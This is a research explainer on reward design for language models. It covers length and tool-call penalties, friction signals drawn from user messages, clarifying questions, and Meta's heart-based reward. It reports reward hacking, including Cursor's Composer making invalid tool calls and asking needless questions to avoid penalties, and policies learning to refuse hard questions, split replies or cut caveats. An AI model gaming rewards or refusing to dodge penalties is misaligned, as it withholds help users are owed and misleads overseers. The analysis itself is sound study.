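Compared with a version of the same model trained without targets but with the same 4,000-token limit, the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost about 1% in accuracy with the exact target and nothing with the maximum. With the maximum, it often used as few as half the tokens of the exact version. The original model had trained with a limit of 24,000 tokens, and Aggarwal and Welleck only suggest that their method could match it after longer training.

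Average reply length came within about 3% of the target on mathematics and within 20 to 40% on other subjects. A single reply may miss by more, because replies that are too long and too short cancel out in the average.

The Korean company Naver has also used the method to train a commercial model. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), it trained with the exact reward for about 300 steps and the maximum for about 100. It used five fixed budgets between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens instead of random targets, so that the model would learn to follow them faster.

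### Charges relative to other replies

A fixed price or target ignores how much work a question needs. *Kimi k1.5* compares each reply with the others in its group instead:

$$\lambda_i=0.5-\frac{n_i-n_{\min}}{n_{\max}-n_{\min}}$$

The shortest and longest lengths come from all the replies in the group, including the wrong ones. A correct reply receives $\lambda_i$, and a wrong one receives the smaller of $\lambda_i$ and zero. The trainer multiplies this value by a weight and adds it to the reward for correctness.

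| Reply | Tokens | $\lambda_i$ | Length reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 400 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Correct | 1,000 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Wrong | 200 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong | 1,200 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) warns that this design could encourage reward hacking, because it also pushes wrong replies to be shorter, and favours penalising length only in correct ones. The risk depends on whether the group contains a correct reply. If correctness earns 1 point and the weight is below 2, every correct reply still scores higher than every wrong one. But if all the replies are wrong, only length separates their rewards, and training teaches the model to stop sooner on its hardest questions.

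Moonshot found that the penalty could slow early training, so it trained without the penalty first and then switched it on. It also made a short-reasoning version using the penalty, a much lower length limit and other methods. That version scored 94.6 on MATH-500, against 96.2 for the long version, but only 60.8 against 77.5 on the AIME, a much harder competition. The report doesn't show how much of this loss came from the penalty.

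*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) rescales the reward according to relative length and compares several strengths of rescaling. At full strength, replies became much shorter but the model improved little over its starting point. As the strength decreased, performance rose and then levelled off, while replies kept getting longer. The best compromise was about a third of full strength.

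### Charges near the limit

Training software has to cut off replies at some maximum length $L$. It normally treats a truncated reply as wrong, and *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, points out that this can punish sound reasoning merely for being unfinished. Its remedy is a charge that rises gradually over the last $S$ tokens before the limit:

$$r_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}0 & n\le L-S\\[2pt] \dfrac{(L-S)-n}{S} & L-S<n\le L\\[4pt] -1 & n>L\end{cases}$$

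*ReSPO* (2026) uses this length penalty with a limit of 8,192 tokens and an $S$ of 4,096, so a reply of 6,144 tokens loses half a point. Correct answers earn +1 and wrong ones −1, so a correct reply at the limit scores 0, still more than the −1 for a short wrong one. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) uses a version with a floor, so that length can't cancel the whole reward.

The charge doesn't affect most replies, but it may still hinder training. *VL Norm* (2025) tested it on an arithmetic puzzle with a 3-billion-parameter model, applying the charge over an interval of 2,048 tokens. The charge produced the shortest replies of the methods compared, and *VL Norm* concludes that this limited both exploration and performance.

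*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) extends the idea to whole conversations. It divides the total cost, in whatever unit the designer chooses, by a budget, and starts the penalty when the ratio reaches 1. Its task reward runs from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to +1, so it halves DAPO's penalty to keep the two in the same proportion.

### A charge per tool call

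Tool calls take time and money. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, found that models trained only on correct answers often searched for things they already knew. Their method, OTC, multiplies the correctness reward by a factor that falls with the number of calls $m$:

$$r=\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\times\cos\!\left(\frac{m\pi}{2m+c}\right)$$

With $c$ at 4, the value Wang, Qian and colleagues used for search, a correct answer earns 1 with no calls, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two and 0.5 with four. The factor never reaches zero, so correct answers always score higher than wrong ones. When they added the two rewards instead of multiplying them, the policy increased its reward by making fewer calls rather than by answering correctly.

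The version for GRPO uses a target of $k$ calls, the fewest that have produced a correct answer to the same question so far. A correct answer that matches the target gets the full reward. For $k$ above zero, the factor is $\sin(\pi m/(m+k))$, where $m$ is the number of calls used. If the target is two calls, a correct answer with four gets 0.87 of the full reward.

The table compares OTC with the same training without the tool charge. The first five rows use search and the last two use code.

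| Model, test and algorithm | Calls per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, Natural Questions, PPO | 3.3 → 1.0 | 44.9% → 44.6% |
| 7B, HotpotQA, PPO | 3.7 → 1.5 | 38.0% → 38.3% |
| 3B, Natural Questions, PPO | 1.7 → 1.0 | 40.3% → 35.5% |
| 3B, HotpotQA, PPO | 1.7 → 1.0 | 27.9% → 26.0% |
| 3B, Natural Questions, GRPO | 1.4 → 1.0 | 40.4% → 44.4% |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024, GRPO | 2.2 → 1.1 | 23.3% → 20.0% |
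| 7B, AIME 2024, GRPO | 2.1 → 0.7 | 36.7% → 36.7% |

Under PPO, the larger model made about two-thirds fewer searches with almost no loss of accuracy, perhaps because it could answer more questions without searching. The smaller model lost almost five points on Natural Questions. The charge may not explain the whole reduction in searches, because Wang, Qian and colleagues also changed the prompt to tell the model to call tools only when necessary.

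Their preferred measure, tool productivity, is the number of correct answers divided by the number of tool calls. It rose from 0.23 to 0.35 for the 3B model on Natural Questions under PPO, while accuracy fell. A model that nearly stops using tools can score extremely well on this ratio, so accuracy and the number of calls should be reported separately.

### A price that varies with difficulty

A uniform penalty on tool calls and long reasoning discourages them even on questions that need them. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning When Not to Act* that it may suppress useful exploration. They mainly penalize redundant calls on easier questions, and they add attempts without tools to each group so that training can compare the two approaches directly.

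A simple version of a variable price uses the share of the group's replies that are correct, $\hat p$, as a measure of how easy the question is:

$$r=\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\times\big(1-c\,\hat p\,n\big)$$

With $c$ at 0.0005, a correct 600-token reply loses 0.26 if seven of the eight replies are correct, but 0.04 if it is the only correct one. The designer would still need a floor for very long replies.

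*AdaTIR* (2026) penalizes tool calls by an amount that depends on the question's difficulty. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model allowed one call per question, it reports 44.4% fewer calls on AIME 2024 and accuracy 6.6 points above the baseline, and contrasts this with a 14.2% drop in accuracy for OTC. The test has only 30 problems, so 6.6 points is two problems. The 14.2% matches the relative fall from 23.3% to 20.0% in OTC's own results, which is one problem. The idea is sensible, but these differences are too small to show that one penalty is better than the other.

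### A charge per turn

Before large language models, developers trained systems for tasks such as booking a restaurant with a small charge for each turn and a large reward for success. A common choice was

$$R=20\times\mathbb{1}[\text{success}]-T$$

where $T$ is the number of turns. A booking completed in six turns earns 14, and a failure after two turns earns −2. The ratio determines the value of an extra turn. A question to the user is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than one in 20, so the charge also sets a price on clarifying questions.

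If all three deposit conversations succeed, this rule gives A 19 points, B 18 and C 16, which removes the advantage C had when only the tokens in the first reply counted. But while a restaurant system can check whether a booking exists, a chat model can rarely check whether its advice worked. If the system counts a conversation as successful whenever the user stops asking, a discouraging reply can end it early and earn 19 points.

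Penalizing only turns leaves extra text unpenalized. The policy can then avoid follow-up questions by covering every possible case in a 2,000-token reply, most of which the tenant doesn't need. Penalizing visible tokens as well reduces the reward for such replies, and the time estimates at the start of this section are one way to put both penalties in the same unit.

### What the cheapest replies leave out

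Caveats are easy to cut because most users don't need them. Suppose a 60-token warning about a deadline matters to one tenant in 20, and a penalty of 0.001 per token reduces the reward by 0.06 when the warning is included. Even if leaving it out loses a full point whenever it matters, the average loss is 0.05, so the policy earns a higher reward without it. If the judge model doesn't check for the warning, the loss is zero. The designer can add essential caveats to the gate, so that a reply without them doesn't count as correct.

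A model can avoid a length penalty that applies to each reply separately by splitting its answer. If replies under 300 tokens carry no penalty, a 600-token answer split into three 200-token replies incurs none, and the user has to write "go on" twice. The penalty should therefore apply to the total length of the model's replies in the conversation, with a further penalty for the number of turns.

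A refusal often uses the fewest tokens of any reply. With a flat penalty of 0.001 per token, a 20-token refusal scores −0.02, while a 600-token attempt scores 0.4 if it is right and −0.6 if it is wrong. The attempt has the higher expected score only if its chance of being right is above 58%, so the policy will learn to refuse difficult questions. A gate that gives refusals zero removes this incentive, but it also makes a guess score at least as well as an honest "I don't know". Some prompts need a label that makes refusal or uncertainty the correct answer.

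Token and word counts are poor measures of reading effort. "Inventory + photos → letter, 14d → scheme" takes few tokens, but a tenant who doesn't know what the scheme is may spend longer on it than on a full paragraph. Before relying on a length penalty, a designer can give the shorter and longer replies to a few dozen people, time how long they take to work out what to do, and check whether they get it right.

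## Measuring friction, and deciding when to reduce it

Designers can time a few dozen readers but not every user, so they measure effort at scale by searching conversation logs for signs that users had to work to get what they wanted. The table lists the usual signs of friction, with examples from the deposit conversation.

| Trace | What a program can look for | What else it may mean |
|---|---|---|
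| Rephrasing | A message close in meaning to an earlier request | The tenant has a similar question about another flat |
| Correction | "No, I meant the holding deposit" | The tenant left this out of the first message |
| Complaint | "That's useless" | The tenant is angry with the landlord |
| Regeneration | A click on the button for another reply | The tenant likes to compare versions |
| Heavy editing | Few of the model's words survive in the letter the tenant sends | The tenant prefers their own style |
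| Abandonment | No further message | The tenant has what they need |

The product directly records when a user regenerates a response. A program can measure editing by dividing the number of words changed by the number of words in the draft. If a tenant changes 50 words of a 200-word letter, the edit share is 0.25. Finding the first three traces requires reading the user's next message.

### Reading the next message

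*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses a keyword-based program, rather than another model call, to score the user's next message from −1 to 1. Dissatisfaction or a repeated preference lowers the score, and carrying on without a correction raises it. If the similarity between turns is low, the program shrinks the score towards zero, because the user may have changed the subject. It also keeps a running average for each user, so that a habitual complainer's messages don't all count as evidence of bad replies.

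Most projects use a language model as the classifier. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) sorted messages into praise, no feedback and four negative kinds: rephrasing, pointing out an error, pointing out an error with a correction, and asking for clarification. They hand-labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. In the conversations from WildChat, a collection of logs from people who used GPT models for free, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth on, but praise was rare.

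*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta, 2025) found feedback less often in a much larger count, which used GPT-4o to classify the messages in a million WildChat conversations. Of all user messages, 26.5% gave feedback while trying again, 4.8% repeated the request unchanged and 1.25% were praise. Together, these made up about 45% of follow-up messages. The hand-labelled conversations were longer than average, and the Meta classifier counted a substantially reworded request as a new one, which probably explains much of the gap. Both counts describe people talking to models from around 2023, and Jin and colleagues expect the shares to change considerably.

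Detecting feedback automatically is the weak point. Liu and colleagues agreed fairly well when they labelled messages as positive, negative or neither (a kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). GPT-4o-mini, reading whole conversations, found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. A current model should do better, but a designer would still want to check it against a few hundred hand-labelled messages from the product's own logs before trusting it.

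Random errors partly cancel out over many conversations, but systematic errors change what the policy learns. If the classifier misses complaints that begin with "thanks", training could favour replies that make users polite.

The labels still have to become a reward for replies that no user has seen. One way is to train a reward model on the logs to predict friction from the prompt $x$ and the reply $y$:

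$$r(x,y)=-P(\text{friction in the next message}\mid x,y)$$

Other projects use the complaint to write a better reply, simulate the user, or train on live traffic.

### Whether training on feedback helps

Liu and colleagues compared two ways to use negative feedback. In the first, they considered only whether feedback was positive or negative, and used a method called KTO to make replies that drew praise more likely and replies that drew complaints less likely. In the second, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new reply that took the complaint into account, and they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to give that reply to the original request. As a control, GPT-4o-mini also answered the request without seeing the complaint. The table shows the results with WildChat data on MT-Bench, which has short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder ones. Higher scores are better.

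| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Polarity only | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New replies to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

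Using the complaint gave the best scores on the short questions, but on WildBench it did much worse than ignoring the complaint. The best training data for WildBench came from random requests.

One explanation from Liu and colleagues is that WildBench requests are already precise, and that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes. During training the model sees only the user's first message, but the target reply satisfies a wish from the second. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the model learns to give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them. The pasta example comes from *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), in which a judge model classified only 48% of the real feedback it checked as applicable to everyone asking the same question.

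Praise was no more reliable as a signal. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. In logs from Chatbot Arena, many of these requests came from people who were trying to get a model to break its safety rules and praised it when it did.

The Meta method handles personal wishes by having a language model summarise each user's past conversations and showing the policy this summary during training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct revises its reply in response to the user's complaint, and DPO then trains it to prefer the revision to the original. When a judge model compared the results with the original ChatGPT replies, the win rate rose from 32.5% to 52.0%. It reached 46.3% when the model wrote new replies without seeing its first attempt or the complaint, so the feedback accounted for about 6 of the roughly 20 points gained. On AlpacaEval, the feedback made almost no difference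 (35.2% against 34.7%).

Filtering mattered more. Jin and colleagues discarded revisions that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality pairs. Without it, the gain in the user-based evaluation fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. Ten human raters preferred the trained model to the original Llama in 72.6% of comparisons, but they didn't compare it with the version trained without feedback.

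Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, need neither a classifier nor a reward model. They run the policy twice over its own reply $y$, once normally and once with the user's next message $o$ added to the prompt. Each token's advantage is the change in its log probability:

$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

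In their example, a user asks for "YES or NO" and the model answers "YES, water is wet." The user replies, "I said YES or NO only." If the complaint lowers the probability of the comma after "YES" from 0.6 to 0.05, the comma's advantage is −2.5, while the probability of "YES" hardly changes. The method therefore penalises the tokens that caused the complaint, whereas GRPO would penalise the whole reply. After an unrelated message such as "What is 27*4?", the advantages are close to zero.

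Training Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations selected for feedback raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 49.3% to 51.9% and its score on hard prompts from 14.0 to 15.5. With the same number of randomly chosen conversations, the figures were 50.7% and 13.4, so training on noisy logs does little harm but also brings little improvement. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that the method can't distinguish honest feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

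Poor evaluation may hide some of the benefit of user feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had two models revise faulty replies with and without the user's feedback, then checked whether the fault was gone. On real conversations, feedback raised the share of fixed replies from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B. Where only the revision with feedback fixed the fault, a stronger model judging both revisions preferred the fixed one in only 34% of the Gemini cases and 54% of the Qwen cases.

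The exact figures for real conversations are uncertain, because the automatic check for fixes agreed poorly with human annotators there (a kappa of 0.24). It agreed well (0.81) on replies where the researchers had inserted a known error. On those, the judge still chose the fixed Gemini revision only 55% of the time. This bias doesn't fully explain the mixed results from 2025, since the same judge model scored both MT-Bench and WildBench. The 2026 experiments also involved no training.

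For the inserted errors, Gemini repaired 9 more replies in 100 with feedback that explained the fix than with no feedback, and 3 more with feedback that only indicated something was wrong. For Qwen, the figures were 32 and 10. A friction reward is closer to the second kind of feedback, because a bare score doesn't explain how to fix the reply.

*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) therefore seems right to use the next message as a supporting signal. The main reward is still a check of whether the task succeeded, and a simulated user's reaction is used to assign credit to the preceding part of the conversation. This improved the average over nine domains for models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Most of the gain came from telecom support, where the reactions were informative, and results in some domains got worse.

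### What silence hides

Silence from a user is ambiguous. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) separates whether the user likes a reply from whether the user shows it. If only people who like a reply copy it, then

$$P(\text{copy})=P(\text{likes it})\times P(\text{copies it}\mid\text{likes it})$$

Suppose 80% of users like an explanation but only 10% of those copy it, while 50% like a piece of code and 60% of those copy it. Then 8% of users copy the explanation and 30% copy the code. A reward based on copying would rank the code far above the explanation, although fewer users liked the code.

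Confident errors are harder to correct for because they draw few complaints. Suppose the tenant could receive one of two replies. The first confidently states the wrong deadline, and 5% of tenants notice and object. The second gives the right deadline but explains that it depends on when the tenancy ended, and 20% write back to ask what that means. If each follow-up subtracts one point, the wrong reply averages −0.05 and the right one −0.20. More data won't help, since the averages are accurate. The designer needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as the adviser's notes, which can be used in a correctness gate. A short survey of randomly chosen silent users would at least show how many had given up.

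### When a question saves effort

Clarifying questions add friction immediately and may save more later. A model should ask when

$$p\times C_{\text{redo}}>C_{\text{question}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of misunderstanding the request, $C_{\text{redo}}$ the user's cost of a misunderstanding and $C_{\text{question}}$ the cost of answering. Suppose answering takes a minute and redoing the work takes five. With a 30% chance of misunderstanding, asking saves 1.5 minutes on average and costs one, since $0.3\times5>1$. At 10% it saves only half a minute, since $0.1\times5<1$, and the model should go ahead.

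The rule assumes that the user's answer will resolve the uncertainty. If the user can answer only half the time, the expected saving at a 30% risk falls to 0.75 minutes, and the question is no longer worth asking. When a mistake is hard to undo, a question is worth asking at a lower risk. If the tenant would lose 50 minutes by acting on the wrong advice, even a 10% risk justifies asking. A model can also answer and state its assumption ("I've assumed you rent in England"), which the user can check in a few seconds.

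The chance of misunderstanding is the hardest term to estimate. A designer can sample ten replies and count how many are based on a different interpretation of the request, but a model whose replies have lost variety may make the same wrong assumption in all ten.

### Simulating the rest of the conversation

A reward for the current reply alone will nearly always favour an answer over a question, because a question hasn't solved anything yet. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score the conversation that follows instead. After each candidate reply, a language model playing the user continues the conversation for a few turns, and the program scores each continuation $t$ by

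$$R(t)=S(t)-\min(\lambda n,\,1)+J(t)$$

Here $S$ is success at the user's task, the middle term is a token penalty capped at 1, and $J$ is a judge model's score from 0 to 1 for interactivity. The candidate's reward is the average over its simulated continuations. Looking two turns ahead balanced quality and computing time well.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model immediately writes one that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't want. The trained model first asks which tokenizer to use and how to handle errors. A judge that sees only the immediate reply rates the finished function higher, but the question rates higher when the replies are judged by simulated continuations of the conversation.

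The table compares the original Llama-3.1-8B, the same model with a prompt that encourages questions, and one trained version of CollabLLM, all talking to simulated users.

| | Original | Prompted | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target document (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding problems solved | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
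| Model's tokens per mathematics conversation | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |
| Interactivity when writing documents | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The gains in task success are real but small in absolute terms. Interactivity rose most, which isn't surprising, since it was part of the reward.

Better evidence comes from a study in which 201 people wrote documents with one of the three models. People were 17.6% more satisfied with CollabLLM than with the original model, and they spent 10.4% less time on the work. The prompted model took longer than the original because it often asked unnecessary questions.

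CollabLLM also asks too often in some settings. On a test of ambiguous and clear questions about a text, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the original model, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. If nine requests in ten are clear, it would ask 249 needless questions per 1,000 requests, compared with 86 for the original model.

The formula could encourage this because it rewards interactivity even when the task fails. A lively conversation that fails might get 0 for success, −0.3 for tokens and 0.9 for interactivity, for a total of 0.6. A long, dull conversation that succeeds might get 1, −0.7 and 0.2, for a total of 0.5. Counting interactivity only when the task succeeds would remove this incentive.

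### Pricing questions by the effort of answering

CollabLLM penalizes questions for their length but not for the effort needed to answer them. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty for that effort. Its method, PPP, uses a language model to make precise tasks vague and gives the precise versions to a simulated user. The simulated user then classifies each question by how much effort it takes to answer.

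- **Low effort:** the precise request contains the answer. In the deposit example, this might be "When did you move out?"
- **Medium effort:** the user thinks about it and can't answer, as with "Which scheme holds your deposit?"
- **High effort:** the user has to do extra work, as with "Can you compare the two inventories and list the differences?"

A session earns 0.05 if all its questions are low-effort, and loses 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one. The program adds this to the task score and to a reward for following the user's stated preferences, such as asking questions only at the start. When Sun and colleagues evaluate a session, they also count a wrong answer to a vague request as high effort if the agent asked nothing. The user has to find and fix the error in that case, so an agent can't get a good friction score just by not asking questions.

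They trained a 36-billion-parameter model to find the parts of a program that need changing. The middle column shows how well it found them, and the last column shows the share of sessions that required only low effort.

| Reward | Task score (F1) | Low-effort sessions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.6 | 43.7% |
| Task only | 56.8 | 42.5% |
| Task and preferences | 53.4 | 37.8% |
| Task, preferences and question price | 56.3 | 75.6% |

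The penalty nearly doubled the share of low-effort sessions, with almost no loss in task performance. The effect was much smaller on a second task, searching for hard-to-find information, where 47.7% of sessions were low-effort with the penalty and 44.8% without it.

Sun and colleagues clip the total reward to between 0 and 1 before they compute advantages, which limits what the agent can learn from the penalties for harder questions. Leaving preferences aside, a fully correct session scores 1 with only easy questions, 0.9 with one medium-effort question and 0.5 with one high-effort question. A session that fails completely scores 0.05 if every question was easy and 0 otherwise. After one medium- or high-effort question, a completely failed session therefore scores 0 however many more questions the agent asks.

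### Simulated users are too patient

Both methods learn from language models that play users, and these simulated users differ from people in ways that particularly affect questions. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones. A real customer might write, "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah", while a simulator often supplies the full name, email address, order number and date. One simulator gave 4.8 such identifiers per message, compared with 2.6 for people. Simulators also used less accusatory language and often politely tried another approach where a person would protest.

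An agent gets little practice at drawing out missing information from simulated users like these, and they answer its sixth question in as friendly a way as its first. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) also describes prompted simulators as predictable and cooperative. Fine-tuning a simulator on real users' messages makes it more realistic, but the simulator that gave 4.8 identifiers per message was fine-tuned this way. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing, and proposes combining simulators with complementary behaviour as a first step towards narrowing it.

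The CollabLLM study with real people shows that simulation can still be useful. PPP's fixed penalties also help, since they penalise user effort even when the simulated user doesn't mind. But a designer should base those penalties on real users' behaviour, for example by measuring how often people abandon a conversation after one, two or three questions.

### Asking in order to avoid a penalty

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model on the reactions of real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns the reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases the new version. In a comparison on live traffic, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell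 by 3.13%. The company gives no sample sizes or error margins.

Composer also learned two ways around the reward during training. One was to make invalid tool calls, which it normally uses to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded examples that contained an invalid call, so the model learned to make one on tasks it was likely to fail and thereby avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

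In the second case, part of the reward came from the edits the model made, and the reward couldn't penalize code the model didn't write. The model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and the share of replies that contained edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward, though it hasn't published the old or new formula.

In a simple reward scheme, an edit earns +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it, and a question earns 0. An edit with success probability $p$ then earns $2p-1$ on average, so the model has an incentive to ask a question whenever $p$ is below 0.5, even if the request is perfectly clear and the answer won't help. A penalty of 0.1 per question only lowers the threshold to 0.45.

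Scoring the session through to the final edit works better. If the question raises the chance of success from $p$ to $p'$, asking first earns $2p'-1-0.1$. This beats editing at once only if the question adds more than five percentage points. The program also has to score sessions that end without an edit. If they earn 0, the model can still avoid the penalty by asking questions until the user leaves.

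Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training, because real users notice when a model doesn't do its job. That is plausible for broken tool calls, but Cursor found the fall in editing because it was tracking the edit rate, and a reward based on complaints might not have revealed it. Designers who reward low friction should track how often the model asks questions, refuses and acts, as well as the reward.

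### Deliberate friction

Questions and pauses have so far counted as friction to minimise unless they help with the user's current task. Some researchers, however, want models to slow people down. *Better Slow than Sorry* (2025) defines "positive friction" as deliberately slowing an interaction for a long-term benefit. This may be unnecessary for the task and users may find it intrusive, but it can make them reconsider an uncertain assumption. *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework: Slow Down and Don't Break Things* (2025) received funding from a DARPA (US defence research agency) programme on friction and accountability in conversation.

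The argument for interrupting users is that they don't always know what to ask for. A tenant who wants a letter threatening court action may not know that a free dispute scheme exists, and a model that writes the letter without mentioning the scheme causes no friction but serves the tenant badly. In the CollabLLM study, one participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", while another praised the trained model for raising things they had never thought of. The argument is strongest when a mistake would be serious or irreversible, because the user can't fix it by sending another message.

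One reason to reduce friction is that users have the right to decide how to spend their time. Most people who ask for a letter have already decided to send one, and they know more about their situation than the model does. Repeated warnings can also teach people to skip them, including the important ones. Participants in the same study disliked being asked the same questions repeatedly, and one complained of having to repeat information to CollabLLM itself.

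Part of the disagreement is about numbers. If a challenge takes a minute and saves one user in 20 from a mistake that wastes two hours, it saves six minutes per user on average. If it helps only one in 200, it saves about 36 seconds and isn't worth the minute. Arithmetic can't settle whether a model should interrupt someone who has said they don't want it to, or who should have to give up time when most users gain nothing.

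A reward based on the user's next message is biased against deliberate friction. It captures the user's irritation immediately, but the log has no record of a mistake the user avoided. Training on such a reward will tend to remove useful challenges along with useless ones. A designer who wants to keep some challenges can exempt them from the friction penalty in specified situations, such as before the user makes a payment or sends a legal threat. To find out whether these challenges help, the designer can show them to a random half of the users in those situations and, a few weeks later, compare what the two groups did and whether they regretted it.

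## Using approval and engagement as rewards

Complaints and rephrased requests show designers where replies fail. To learn what users like, companies also measure approval, through buttons and ratings, and engagement, which is how much people use the product.

| Signal | What it records | How often it occurs | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart on a reply | Liking, often of the tone | About one reply in 1,000 at Meta | People who feel warmly, often as they leave |
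| Thumbs up or down | Approval, or a fault | Rare | People pleased or annoyed enough to click |
| Star rating | A mark for one reply | The Chai app asks about 5% of replies | People willing to answer a survey |
| Sentiment of the next message | The user's mood, whatever caused it | Whenever the user writes back | Everyone who keeps talking |
| Conversation length | Interest, or a problem that drags on | Every conversation | Everyone |
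| Return visits | Usefulness, habit, or a problem that came back | Once per user, days or weeks later | Everyone |

Rewarding engagement can reverse the ranking that friction gives. In the deposit example, a reward for longer conversations ranks C first, because C leads to the most follow-up questions. Rewarding approval might give another order, since the tenant could tap a heart for any reply that calls the landlord a crook.

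### How Meta turned hearts into a reward

The most detailed public account of training on approval is *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), by Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta. Users of the company's chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. They give hearts to about 0.1% of replies, mostly in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing. Often they do so to end a conversation on a friendly note.

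Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs after checking how each signal was associated with retention, which they defined as a new user still being active between days 8 and 14. Their regression controlled for how much people used the chatbot on their first day. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of first-day replies with hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same rise was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs up and 7% lower odds for thumbs down. If 40% of users normally stay, 8% higher odds means 41.9% stay.

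This is weak support for the choice. Ten percentage points is a hundred times the usual rate of hearts. The best result in Meta's later live test raised the rate from 0.100% to 0.128%, and by the regression's estimate, a change that small would raise the odds of retention by about 0.02%. That also assumes that hearts make people stay, but people who already like the product may both give hearts and keep using it. The published results of the live test cover hearts but not retention.

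A random sample of a million replies would contain only about 1,000 hearts. Han and colleagues therefore built a set of a million replies in which 10% had hearts, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict a heart from the reply and up to ten earlier turns. The extra hearts inflate the predicted probabilities but don't change how the replies rank. Dividing the predicted odds by about 111 corrects for this, so a prediction of 50% becomes 0.9%.

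Given one reply with a heart and one without, the classifier scored the reply with the heart higher 85% of the time. But the two replies usually came from different conversations, so this figure, like a pooled correlation, can reflect differences between conversations as well as between replies. If companionship makes up a tenth of messages but attracts more than half of all hearts, the classifier can score well just by recognising companionship chats.

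Han and colleagues studied part of this problem using annotators' comparisons instead of hearts. They discarded one reply from each pair, trained a classifier on the remaining likes and dislikes, and tested it on choosing between two replies to the same prompt. It was only 3% less accurate than a model trained on whole pairs. The training method therefore seems sound, but the test provides little evidence about how well hearts distinguish between replies to the same prompt.

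The classifier also predicted how often live users gave hearts. Its average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, so the correlation is strong even at the low end. Meta's developers had not trained any of the ten to earn hearts, so the figure shows only how well the classifier worked before a model was optimised for them. It also measures agreement with hearts, not with quality. The classifier was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it gave proper refusals low scores because users seldom reward them. Filtering unsafe examples out of the training data barely helped.

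### What the heart reward changed

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used reward models for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), and they differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. At each step the model wrote four replies to a prompt and learned from the highest-scoring one, with a KL penalty. Meta then tested the versions on live users.

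| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts, live | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

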